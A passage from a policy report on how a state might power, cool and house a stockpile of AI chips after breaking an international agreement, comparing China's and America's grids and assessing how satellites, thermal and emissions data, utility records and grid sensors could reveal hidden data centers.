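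Chillers are necessary when the cooling water has to be colder than the outside air. If racks need 20°C water on a 35°C day, a compressor must move heat from the cooler water to the warmer air. Vera Rubin uses 45°C water, so on the same day it can use dry coolers, which are little more than coils and fans, instead of a compressor. This also saves the compressor's electricity, which is why Nvidia quotes a PUE of 1.1.

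Those compressors are also slow to buy. Linesight gives lead times of 36 to 40 weeks for air-cooled chillers in Europe and 23 to 32 weeks for the units that blow cooled air through the halls. A hundred thousand H100s give off about 145 MW of heat in the halls, which would take roughly 75 to 100 large chillers to remove. A state could avoid some of this delay by starting in winter and cooling with filtered outside air, or by renting cooling equipment. Musk has said that xAI rented about a quarter of America's mobile cooling capacity for its first Memphis site.

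The equipment a state must find therefore depends on the chip generation. A large number of H100s needs a lot of air cooling. The same computing power in Vera Rubin chips, measured by peak 8-bit speed, fits into about 157 racks that give off 32 to 39 MW of heat. These racks cannot run without pipework, pumps and heat exchangers, but the quantities are small enough to buy in advance. GB200-class racks are the hardest to equip because they need both liquid and air cooling. They can take water above 40°C, so a builder short of time could remove most of their heat without chillers.

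Advanced cooling equipment may be hard to get in large quantities. In a Turner & Townsend survey reported in Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector*, 83 percent of experts thought the supply chain was poorly equipped to deliver the advanced cooling that densely packed data halls need.

### Halls, modules and tents

An ordinary data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Builders have tried to shorten this by making large sections in factories. The developer DataOne used precast walls and prefabricated equipment for a data center in New Jersey that the cloud company Nebius rents. It announced in March 2025 that the first 50 MW would take four months.

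Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that they took 10 or 11. The shell went up remarkably fast, but some suppliers delivered late, and fitting the electrical and cooling systems took far longer. Satellite images show crews still installing the second half of the chillers in mid-December. Buyers also have to wait for prefabricated cooling modules, because the factories that assemble them are short of skilled workers and capacity.

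Meta put up tents at New Albany, Ohio. The Information reports that they shelter both chips and cooling equipment and are of a type common at sporting events and conventions, but it doesn't say how long they took to build. A tent replaces only the building's shell, which was the quick part in New Jersey, so it probably saves a few months over a conventional building and much less over a prefabricated one. xAI avoided building a shell in Memphis by moving into an existing factory.

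### When thousands of chips pause together

The chips in a training run compute and pause together, which puts an unusual strain on a power supply. Jensen and colleagues calculate that a job on 50,000 H100-class chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, switching between the two in milliseconds. Power use also drops across all the chips at once when they save their progress or the job crashes.

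Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured the power drawn by a large training job and found that most of the fluctuation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Generators and long power lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up an oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes build up a swing. Long lines tend to respond below 1 cycle a second, and generators in the same plant oscillate against each other at roughly 1 to 2.5. A turbine's shaft can twist back and forth at 7 or more cycles a second, and prolonged twisting can break it.

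Engineers can't design the plant around a single frequency of power fluctuation. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the frequency stays roughly constant during a training run but differs between runs, depending on the model, software and hardware.

The swings strain a small private plant much more than a national grid. The figures from Jensen and colleagues scale up to a swing of about 56 MW for 100,000 H100s. A gas turbine that can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute would need several minutes to follow a change that is over in a second. In the meantime, the difference between the turbine's output and the chips' demand speeds up or slows down the spinning generators.

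Suppose a private plant has 240 MW of generators running, with enough spinning mass to store three seconds of full output, or 720 megajoules. If the chips pause for half a second, the plant produces 28 megajoules too much. That is 3.9 percent of the stored energy, and since energy rises with the square of speed, the generators speed up by 1.9 percent. The frequency rises from 60 to about 61.2 hertz, well outside the American grid's normal range of 59.9 to 60.1. On a grid with 160 GW of similar generators running, the same pause moves the frequency by about two thousandths of a hertz, several hundred times less. Real plants have controls that reduce the effect.

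Oscillations can affect large grids too. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off one of about 200 MW that spread far beyond the state. Jensen and colleagues write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away, while Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption. Some other grid operators, like SPP, limit how fast large users may change their draw. Song and colleagues report limits from 10 MW a minute in Alberta to 60 in Denmark.

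Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Filler work.** Software gives the chips pointless arithmetic whenever their power drops. It needs no new equipment and slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wastes electricity, and a fault in the filler can crash the training job.
- **A power floor in the chip.** GB200-class chips can hold their own draw above a set level and limit how fast it changes. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of maximum power, energy use rose 10.5 percent. Short peaks above the maximum still leave a swing of at least 20 percent.
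- **Batteries in the racks.** These charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. They waste little energy and can even lower the peak, but they cost the most, and covering a full start-up or shutdown would take very large ones.

The paper recommends combining rack batteries with one of the other two. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a software method that the company could deploy quickly on its existing machines. Oracle also warns that the smoothing features built into some Nvidia racks last only one to two years, depending on use. That short lifespan matters to a cloud company but hardly at all to a state planning a run of a few weeks.

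These remedies make power swings a smaller obstacle than one would expect from the physics. A state whose generators can already carry the peak can hold the load flat without adding more. It needs only extra fuel, perhaps enough for 8,000 MWh on top of the 76,000 MWh that a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s uses. Software filler would lengthen a 17-day run by less than a day.

A crash is harder to cover because the filler work stops too, so a private plant needs batteries or resistor banks to absorb the surplus power. Large site batteries can do this, such as the Tesla Megapacks xAI has used in Memphis, but they don't protect the wiring between the batteries and the racks. A state that only runs finished models mostly avoids the problem. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference does not create similar patterns of power use.

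### What a state could store and what it must build

A stockpile has one advantage over a commercial project, which is that its chips do not change. Core Scientific blamed part of its delay at Denton, Texas, on having to redesign the site after problems with Nvidia's GB200. A state with chips already in storage can order matching equipment years ahead. It could keep these items ready:

- complete servers or racks, with network switches and cables;
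- pad-mounted transformers, switchgear and distribution units, which suit many sites;
- a high-voltage transformer, but only if the state already knows which line it will connect to;
- air handlers and chillers for H100s, or pumps, heat exchangers and dry coolers for newer racks;
- generators, fuel and batteries, all of which need some upkeep;
- tents or prefabricated halls, and smoothing software tested on a small cluster.

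Crews have to do the rest on the spot, although a state could finish some of it before the decision to break an agreement if it accepted the risk of discovery:

- level the ground and pour foundations for transformers, generators and cooling equipment;
- connect the site to a power line, a gas pipeline or both;
- lay cables and fiber, and run, clean and pressure-test the coolant pipes;
- set the protective devices so that a fault in one hall does not shut down the others;
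- raise the load in steps until the whole cluster runs, replacing whatever fails.

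## China's electricity surplus and grid construction

In January 2026 Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum that companies would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on — except for China". Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026) paired his remark with the view of David Fishman, a Shanghai-based power consultant at the Lantau Group, who called connecting new data centers to the grid "a non-issue in China". If they are right, an analyst could almost leave electricity out of an estimate for a Chinese stockpile. They are mostly right about generation, but China's enormous total capacity, which is usually cited to support their view, is much weaker evidence than it seems. A site also still needs a substation and a data hall.

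### The two grids in figures

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 3,890 GW at the end of 2025; 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026 | about 1,300 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | about 53 GW |
| Electricity used in 2025 | 10,368 TWh | about 4,200 TWh |
| Highest demand | 1,557 GW (August 7, 2026) | about 760 GW (July 2025) |
| Grid investment in 2025 | 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) | roughly $100 billion |

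A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. The Chinese figures come from the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government's energy regulator. Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) reported the NEA's year-end capacity figures, Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026) reported its October update, and China Information News (2026) reported its demand figures for 2025. The American figures are rounded from US Energy Information Administration data, except for grid spending, which is an industry estimate.

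China's power system is growing more slowly in 2026. The NEA's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports that demand from January to October was 8,944 TWh, up 3.7 percent from a year earlier, after 5 percent growth in 2025. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects companies to add a little over 350 GW of generating capacity this year, according to National Business Daily's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). That is about a third less than in 2025, but still more than a quarter of total US capacity.

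China's grid spending is rising. Xinhua reported in October 2026, from an NEA briefing, that the grid companies had invested more than 600 billion yuan by the end of September. That was two-thirds of the year's plan, which implies about 900 billion yuan for 2026. The electricity council, which counts only grid projects, puts investment over the same nine months at 459 billion yuan. Yicai reported in July that the government plans more than 5 trillion yuan of grid investment from 2026 to 2030. China and the United States spent similar sums on their grids in 2025, but American utilities put much of theirs into replacing old equipment, while China is still extending its network.

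### Why installed capacity is not spare capacity

China's generating capacity is 2.7 times its peak demand. Fishman told Fortune in August 2025 that the country's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. Yet in September 2021, around 20 provinces cut power to factories because generators had run short of affordable coal, even though capacity was about twice the peak.

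Half of today's capacity is wind and solar, which run only part of the time. Across all plants, the average unit ran for 2,406 hours from January to October, a third of the time. In July an NEA official warned of hot days without wind and evening peaks without sun, Science and Technology Daily reported. China had 167 GW of battery and similar storage by the end of September, according to the NEA's October briefing, but at full output it lasts only 2.6 hours on average.

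Reserves also differ by region. Before the summer, the NEA expected some provinces in the east, center and south to be short of power at peak hours, the north and northeast to be in balance, and the northwest to have a surplus (Lu (2026), in *7月以来全国用电负荷两度刷新历史纪录，电力保供两手抓*). Provinces share power, up to 278 GW on July 14, but transmission lines limit how much the northwest can send.

*Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026), a study from two energy research groups, estimates that Chinese grids turned away 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, an average of 83 GW. The estimate includes officially unreported waste, so it is less certain than the NEA's figures. Losses were 15 to 30 percent in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, and under 3 percent in coastal provinces such as Guangdong and Jiangsu. A shortage of power lines caused only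 part of the waste. Coal plants also hold contracts that reserve much of the market for them, and a running coal unit cannot reduce its output below a minimum level.

### An estimate of the firm surplus

No official figure exists for China's firm surplus, the capacity left over at the grid's worst hour, but published numbers allow a rough estimate.

1. Without wind and solar, China has about 2,120 GW of coal, gas, hydropower, nuclear and other plants.
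2. Some are under repair, and drought limits hydropower. If 85 percent can run at the worst hour, that leaves 1,800 GW.
3. The record demand of 1,557 GW leaves about 245 GW.
4. Holding back a tenth of that demand for breakdowns and forecasting errors leaves about 90 GW.

The 85 percent figure is an assumption. The surplus disappears at 80 percent and more than doubles, to 195 GW, at 90 percent. Goldman Sachs analysts expect China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, triple what they expect the world's data centers to need, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI Race* (2025).

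Recent experience suggests that China has a surplus of power rather than a shortage. Officials said at the NEA's July briefing that no province had ordered users to cut back that summer, and that companies had added 110 GW of coal, gas and hydropower in a year. Demand in August peaked only 49 GW above the 2025 record, so spare capacity is probably growing by tens of gigawatts a year. Qin and Shearer counted another 204 GW of coal plants under construction in mid-2026.

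The next table compares the 90 GW with the facility power of the three stockpiles, for H100s at 1.9 kW each and for Huawei chips with the same peak 8-bit speed.

| Stockpile | H100s | Older Ascends | Ascend 950DTs | Largest figure as a share of 90 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 19 MW | 25–29 MW | 44–51 MW | 0.06% |
| 100,000 H100e | 190 MW | 252–294 MW | 438–511 MW | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 1.9 GW | 2.5–2.9 GW | 4.4–5.1 GW | 6% |

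China's electricity surplus could also power the country's entire AI fleet. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of that capacity came from older Ascend chips, it would need 5 to 6 GW.

Even if China had no firm surplus at peak demand, that would be true for only a few hours a year. Demand averaged about 1,400 GW in July 2026 and 1,170 GW in October, so a state that ran its chips in October rather than July would have about 230 GW more room on average. In the first half of the year, the 1,263 GW coal fleet ran at 46 percent of capacity. Grid operators can also ask users to cut back, and the electricity council estimates this adjustable demand at more than 90 GW.

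### How quickly China connects large users

The Carnegie Endowment's comparison of building times does not include China. The closest comparison is the UAE, at 22 months, because officials there can order state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the Chinese system can likewise override local opposition and fast-track permits, and that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. On their evidence, a commercial project in China should take less than two years, though they give no estimate.

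Data centers' electricity use gives a more direct measure. From January to October 2026, internet data services, as classified by the NEA, used 89.2 TWh, 40.8 percent more than a year earlier. The increase equals about 3.5 GW of constant load, nearly twice what a million H100s need. China's grid therefore already adds more data center load in an ordinary year than the largest stockpile would need, without emergency orders, although some of the growth came from existing sites filling up. At the Shaoguan cluster in Guangdong, electricity use in the first seven months of 2026 was more than four times what it was a year earlier (Yicai, August 2026), though the cluster is young and such growth is easier from a small base.

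The NEA forecasts that computing will use 800 TWh a year by 2030, about 6 percent of national demand. That means demand from computing would grow by more than 100 TWh each year, equivalent to 11 GW of constant load. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts the share at 2.3 percent, and BloombergNEF puts it at about 2 percent. Even under the lower forecasts, grid planners are preparing for far more load than a stockpile of AI chips would add.

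China also builds long-distance power lines quickly. Construction of the line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing began in August 2023, and the line entered service 22 months later, in June 2025. The International Energy Agency gives four to eight years for long lines in advanced economies. The Hami-Chongqing line runs 2,260 kilometers and carries up to 6 GW, a fifth of Chongqing's peak demand, according to Xinhua's *How China's grid powers through peak summer demand* (2026). Before it opened, a parts maker in Chongqing had to shift production away from July and August to avoid power shortages.

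The fastest case is Wuhan's Huoshenshan hospital, which builders finished in about ten days in early 2020. Crews from State Grid, the largest grid company, gave it a supply of roughly 15 MW, close to what 10,000 H100s need, in about a week. The site was at the edge of a large city with strong local lines, and the whole country's attention was on it, so this is the fastest a government can be expected to connect a site, and most connections would take longer.

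China also makes its own transformers. By a common industry estimate, it has about 60 percent of the world's production capacity, along with most of the special steel used in transformer cores. According to trade reports, the wait for a large unit from a Chinese factory is about a year, compared with an American average of 128 weeks. The government could get transformers sooner because it owns the grid companies and can redirect units intended for other substations. China does 900 billion yuan of grid work in a year, so there are many such units.

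### Western hubs and idle halls

In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a program that steers data centers toward eight national hubs. Four of the hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where power is cheap. Ma (2026) finds in the Carnegie China commentary *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. He interprets the latest five-year energy plan as an attempt to use computing to absorb that surplus.

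According to Global Neighbours, planners at Zhongwei in Ningxia choose the location and size of data centers based on the available power. Some sites are getting private lines from wind and solar farms, but by September 2026 provinces had approved only 12 such links for computing. Most data centers are still near the coast, and Wood Mackenzie expects those in Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang alone to need 148 TWh by 2030.

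Many of the data halls are underused. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built for a boom in AI training that then faded, often in places too remote to serve customers well. The 80 percent figure comes from industry sources, not a count. The official target gives a more cautious indication. It called for at least 60 percent of capacity to be in use by the end of 2025, so up to 40 percent could be idle even if China met it.

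According to Rystad, data centers used about 1.2 percent of China's electricity in 2025, or 14 GW on average. The empty racks could therefore have several gigawatts of supply. Growth in 2026 has probably filled some of them, and older racks cannot power an H100 server. But idle halls are still the best reason to expect a Chinese state to switch on a stockpile quickly, because they already have the transformers and cooling that a new site would have to wait for.

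Bloomberg found in 2025 that Chinese companies planned data centers for about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, most of them in Xinjiang, with about 70 percent of the computing in a single compound. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and by June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. All 115,000 chips would need about 220 MW, which is small for Xinjiang, a region that exports gigawatts.

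It was less certain that the chips would arrive. American officials thought only about 25,000 restricted chips were in China, and people who knew the black market doubted that anyone could smuggle 100,000. Epoch AI later estimated that 466,000 chips had been smuggled, which makes that doubt look misplaced but does not show that any went to Xinjiang. Either way, the plans show that officials can approve sites and power before the hardware arrives.

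### Subsidies and smelters

Chinese data centers pay about 3 US cents per kWh for power, a third of the American price, according to a Washington Post calculation that China Daily (2026) repeats. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. But electricity prices hardly affect activation time. The 76,000 MWh for a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s costs $2.3 million at 3 cents per kWh and about $7 million at the American price, and a government could afford either. The subsidies are more important as evidence that provinces have power they want to sell.

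The cuts to Yunnan's aluminum smelters show how fast officials can reduce a large load. The province relies on hydropower, and when its rivers ran low in September 2022 it ordered smelters to cut their power use by 10 percent, then by up to 30 percent later that month. In February 2023 it raised the cut to about 40 percent. It let the smelters restart that June, but in November it ordered new cuts that shut about 1.15 million tonnes of yearly capacity within weeks. At 14 MWh a tonne, that capacity uses 1.8 GW, about what a million H100s need.

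Those orders responded to a shortage, so the power they saved was not available for other uses. In a normal year, the same orders would free power at substations built for hundreds of megawatts. The chips would still need data halls beside those substations or spare line capacity to another site. But the government has repeatedly switched off 1.8 GW of industry within a few weeks, so it has little reason to worry about the hours when the grid is most strained.

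### The case that power is not the point

Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, takes the opposing view in Bloomberg's article. He grants that "China has an abundance of energy" but thinks the United States leads in chips and models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and expect the figure to be 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI as the four largest Chinese ones.

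This is a good argument about who will lead in AI, but it is not relevant to how long a state needs to switch on chips it already has. If chips are scarce, more electricity is available for each one, so the wait for power is shorter.

A stronger objection is that Chinese chips are inefficient. The Financial Times reported that they used 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, to produce the same output. Measured by electricity used per unit of peak speed, the gap between Huawei's latest design and the H100 is even wider. The extra demand would be negligible for the national grid but significant for a single site. A cluster of 950DTs needs more than twice as many transformers and chillers as a cluster of H100s with the same computing power. A state with mostly Huawei chips would probably have to split them among more sites or wait longer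 for its largest sites.

The remaining objection is distance. Fishman himself told CKGSB, a Beijing business school's magazine, that the most attractive power sources are "all too far away from the load centers" in the east and south. That is a real drawback for a company serving customers in Shanghai, but a training run does not need to be near customers, and trucks can carry the chips to Inner Mongolia or Xinjiang in days. The west also has power that does not depend on the weather. Qin and Shearer count 57 GW of coal plants that opened in the five main exporting provinces between 2022 and mid-2026. But a state that puts its chips in the west gives up many of the finished data halls on the coast, and one that uses the coastal halls has to draw on provinces where power is tight every summer.

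### If the United States used emergency powers

The US government could also suspend much of what slows grid connections at home. In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and make power plants run. The Energy Department has used it since May 2025 to keep old plants open past their retirement dates. The Defense Production Act lets the government give chosen customers priority for scarce parts such as transformers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such orders could fail to work as intended in a fast-moving industry, but they are concerned with the efficiency of a commercial build-out, which matters less in a crisis.

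With these powers, China's lead would nearly disappear for the smaller stockpiles. Either country could easily find a site for 10,000 H100s. For 100,000, both governments could use a converted site or a strong substation, and China would be perhaps a month or two faster, mostly because it has more empty halls and transformers. A million would use only a small part of the 76 GW of flexible demand that the Duke University study found American grids could take, but China would probably still lead by several months, because an American order can reassign existing transformers but not produce new ones, and the United States imports most of its large ones.

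China's advantage in supplying power grows with the number of chips to be switched on. Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) reports that Goldman's Samantha Dart expects almost all American grids to lack critical spare capacity by 2030. Emergency powers can get more out of existing plants and lines, but tens of millions of chips would need new ones. The United States built an average of 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, half the length of one Chinese line, from Hami to Chongqing. China has too few chips to use this advantage today. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025, much of it in data centers that already have power, so an American government that broke an agreement could start by switching on the chips there.

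## Whether the power supply would give a hidden fleet away

Accelerators in storage use no electricity, so nobody can find them by looking for power use. The search becomes useful when a state prepares to run them, because the state then has to build, convert or move equipment. What other governments can notice depends on where the electricity comes from.

| Power supply | What shows from outside | Who has records of it |
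|---|---|---|
| Declared AI data center | No construction, but inspectors lose access | Inspectors, until the state expels them |
| Ordinary data center | Perhaps some extra cooling units | The operator and its utility |
| Bitcoin mine or factory | New cooling equipment, sometimes a new hall | The utility and the equipment suppliers |
| New grid connection | A substation, and often a power line, under construction | The grid operator and transformer makers |
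| On-site gas plant | Turbines or engines, exhaust stacks, a pipeline trench, heat | The gas company and turbine makers |
| Mobile generators | Rows of trailers, heat, exhaust, fuel trucks | Rental companies and fuel suppliers |

Turbine makers, transformer makers and rental companies are often based abroad, and their governments can ask them for sales records without the host state's help. A verifier can get the records of a domestic utility or gas company only with the state's cooperation or by spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' documents as one way to find hidden data centers, along with satellite images, news reports and social media posts. According to the paper, images and public sources would probably work best when inspectors can then visit the suspect sites.

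### What satellite images show

Anyone can buy satellite images, and the host state cannot prevent it. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans beside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Substations are harder to recognize in some countries, including China, where a plain building often covers them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the necessary resolution at 50 centimeters per pixel or better.

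Construction is easier to see than operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Janosov used them in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* to find a clear start of construction at 19 large American sites, 14 of which had lost much of their vegetation. Large projects also involve too many people to stay secret for long. OpenAI's Abilene campus needed a few thousand construction workers for about two years, according to Epoch AI.

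Images also help check owners' claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month, and the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. The Federation's analyst also estimated the capacity of a third substation at xAI's first Memphis site at about 150 MW, because it was roughly the same size as one with a known rating. The local utility's plans listed the same capacity.

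Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units and their fans. Its estimates fall between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other sources, such as chip counts. The method is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because Epoch AI adjusted its model using the same reference data. It also estimates that any single figure has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW of IT power could therefore easily have 71 or 140 MW, enough for 49,000 or 97,000 H100s.

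Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled units at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks use more power.

Even a perfect estimate of a building's power leaves its computing capacity uncertain by a factor of about four, because satellite images cannot show which chips are inside. A building with 100 MW of IT power holds about 69,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, but 256,000 to 312,000 if they are Vera Rubins.

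Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or a permit and then looks for the building. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads, because many look generic.

In November 2025, Epoch AI opened a public database of data centers, described in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an early version covered about 15 percent of the world's AI chips. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. So a small research group tripled its coverage in about a year, while the world's stock of chips also grew. The capacity it misses is weak evidence of what a government could hide,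 because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. But most owners of the sites it covers were not hiding anything.

### The size at which detection fails

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a classifier that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that level (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this pattern to cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out.

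At a site with 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100e uses ordinary air conditioning, of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection is much less reliable for smaller sites.

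Clymer et al. treat 10,000 H100e as equivalent to 10 MW, which is about right for GB200s but not for other chips. At the facility power calculated earlier, 10 MW runs roughly 5,300 H100s, 3,400 to 4,000 H100e of older Huawei Ascends, or 18,000 to 26,000 H100e of Vera Rubin chips. A verifier should therefore state the detection limit in megawatts and convert it for the chips the state is likely to hold. A single site with 10,000 H100s needs 17 to 20 MW, so Clymer's results suggest that satellites would detect it, though not by a wide margin. A 10 MW site with GB200s would be at the detection limit and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about five months.

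This limit comes from one study, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They also report how many data centers the classifier missed but not how many other buildings it wrongly flagged, and a real search depends on both. If a classifier scanned 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads.

The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Intelligence agencies might do better than public researchers at finding such sites. In 2019 President Trump published an American photograph of an Iranian launch site that outside analysts judged several times sharper than commercial images. But sharper pictures do not always show what a building is for.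 American analysts had noticed a building in eastern Syria well before 2007, when photographs from inside it helped convince them that it was a nuclear reactor.

A state with a very large stockpile could split it among small sites, but each additional site would raise the chance of discovery. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, and the discussion below it, the median estimate for a covert Chinese project is 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for later detection. The post says that team members disagreed about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. If the chips were GB200s, they would need about 1.5 GW, which would take 150 sites of 10 MW each. If each site independently had a 2 percent chance of being found, the chance of at least one being found would be 95 percent.

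### Heat, exhaust and fuel

Running equipment gives off heat, so thermal cameras can show which machines are switched on. In the spring of 2025, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis. The city's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images from the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 33 giving off heat. By October, after xAI had removed the extra machines, the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image.

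TechSpot reported that Epoch AI's analysts also saw xAI's turbines across the state line in Mississippi in public satellite images. In both cases the observers already knew where to look, and in Memphis they could fly over the site freely. A state that had broken an agreement would probably close its airspace, leaving only satellites. Thermal satellites are improving. The British company SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows hot cooling systems and substations at 3.5 meters per pixel, and it launched a new satellite with that resolution in March 2026. The method's weakness is that chips that mine bitcoin give off the same heat as chips that train models.

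Burning fuel leaves further traces. A 200 MW gas plant for 100,000 H100s would emit about 2,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, along with nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can map more easily. Researchers at the University of Tennessee analyzed satellite data for Time magazine in 2025 and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around xAI's Memphis site had risen 79 percent since before the company arrived. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and McCormick (2026) discuss Climate TRACE, a coalition McCormick founded to estimate emissions from satellite images using AI rather than relying on government and company reports. A verifier could check such estimates against a state's list of declared power plants. But the European instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide has pixels several kilometers wide, so a plant in an industrial district would be hard to distinguish from nearby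 sources.

Fuel deliveries are easy to see only at large diesel sites. Repeated satellite images would probably show the storage tanks or the 38 tanker trucks a day needed to run 100,000 H100s, but the four trucks a day needed for 10,000 H100s would not stand out. Natural gas arrives by pipeline, and once crews have buried the pipe, a verifier needs the pipeline company's meter readings to detect deliveries.

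### Utility records and the grid

A utility knows how much power each customer draws hour by hour. Most buildings use less at night, while a data center's demand is nearly flat, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest searching billing records for high, steady loads. The search requires the utility's cooperation and misses any site that generates its own power.

Many other customers have steady loads, including bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors could eventually check a list of that length, even with mines and factories added. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 MW, and at that threshold the list would also include millions of ordinary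 American businesses.

Inspectors who find a suspicious load might want to know whether the chips are training a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone could show this if a capable state wanted to mislead the inspectors. They think it would be easier to tell if inspectors could briefly see the code, because they could then learn what power readings each kind of work produces.

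A fainter sign is the small change in grid frequency when a cluster's chips pause together. In principle, a sensor plugged into any wall socket on the same grid can detect it, and the University of Tennessee has run a network of such sensors for years. A verifier could place one in an embassy, or in a neighboring country if the two grids connect directly, without asking the host state. But on a large grid, even the changes caused by 100,000 H100s pausing would be tiny compared with normal variations in frequency. Averaging the readings over a long period might reveal a regular pulse, but it would not show where on the grid the chips were. Many cluster operators also smooth these power swings to protect their equipment, so failing to detect a pulse would be only weak evidence that no hidden fleet was running.

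Sensors near a suspect site can pick up vibration and noise from pumps and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, and as most useful for underground sites hidden from cameras. They are less hopeful about intercepting communications, because most of a training run's data traffic stays inside the building.

### Sites under the sea

Teague and colleagues tested these ideas on an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100e in capsules on the seabed. They calculate that currents in most coastal waters would spread the heat enough to keep surface warming below the natural variation of about 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet, the surface would warm by roughly 0.7 to 2.4°C, which satellites might detect.

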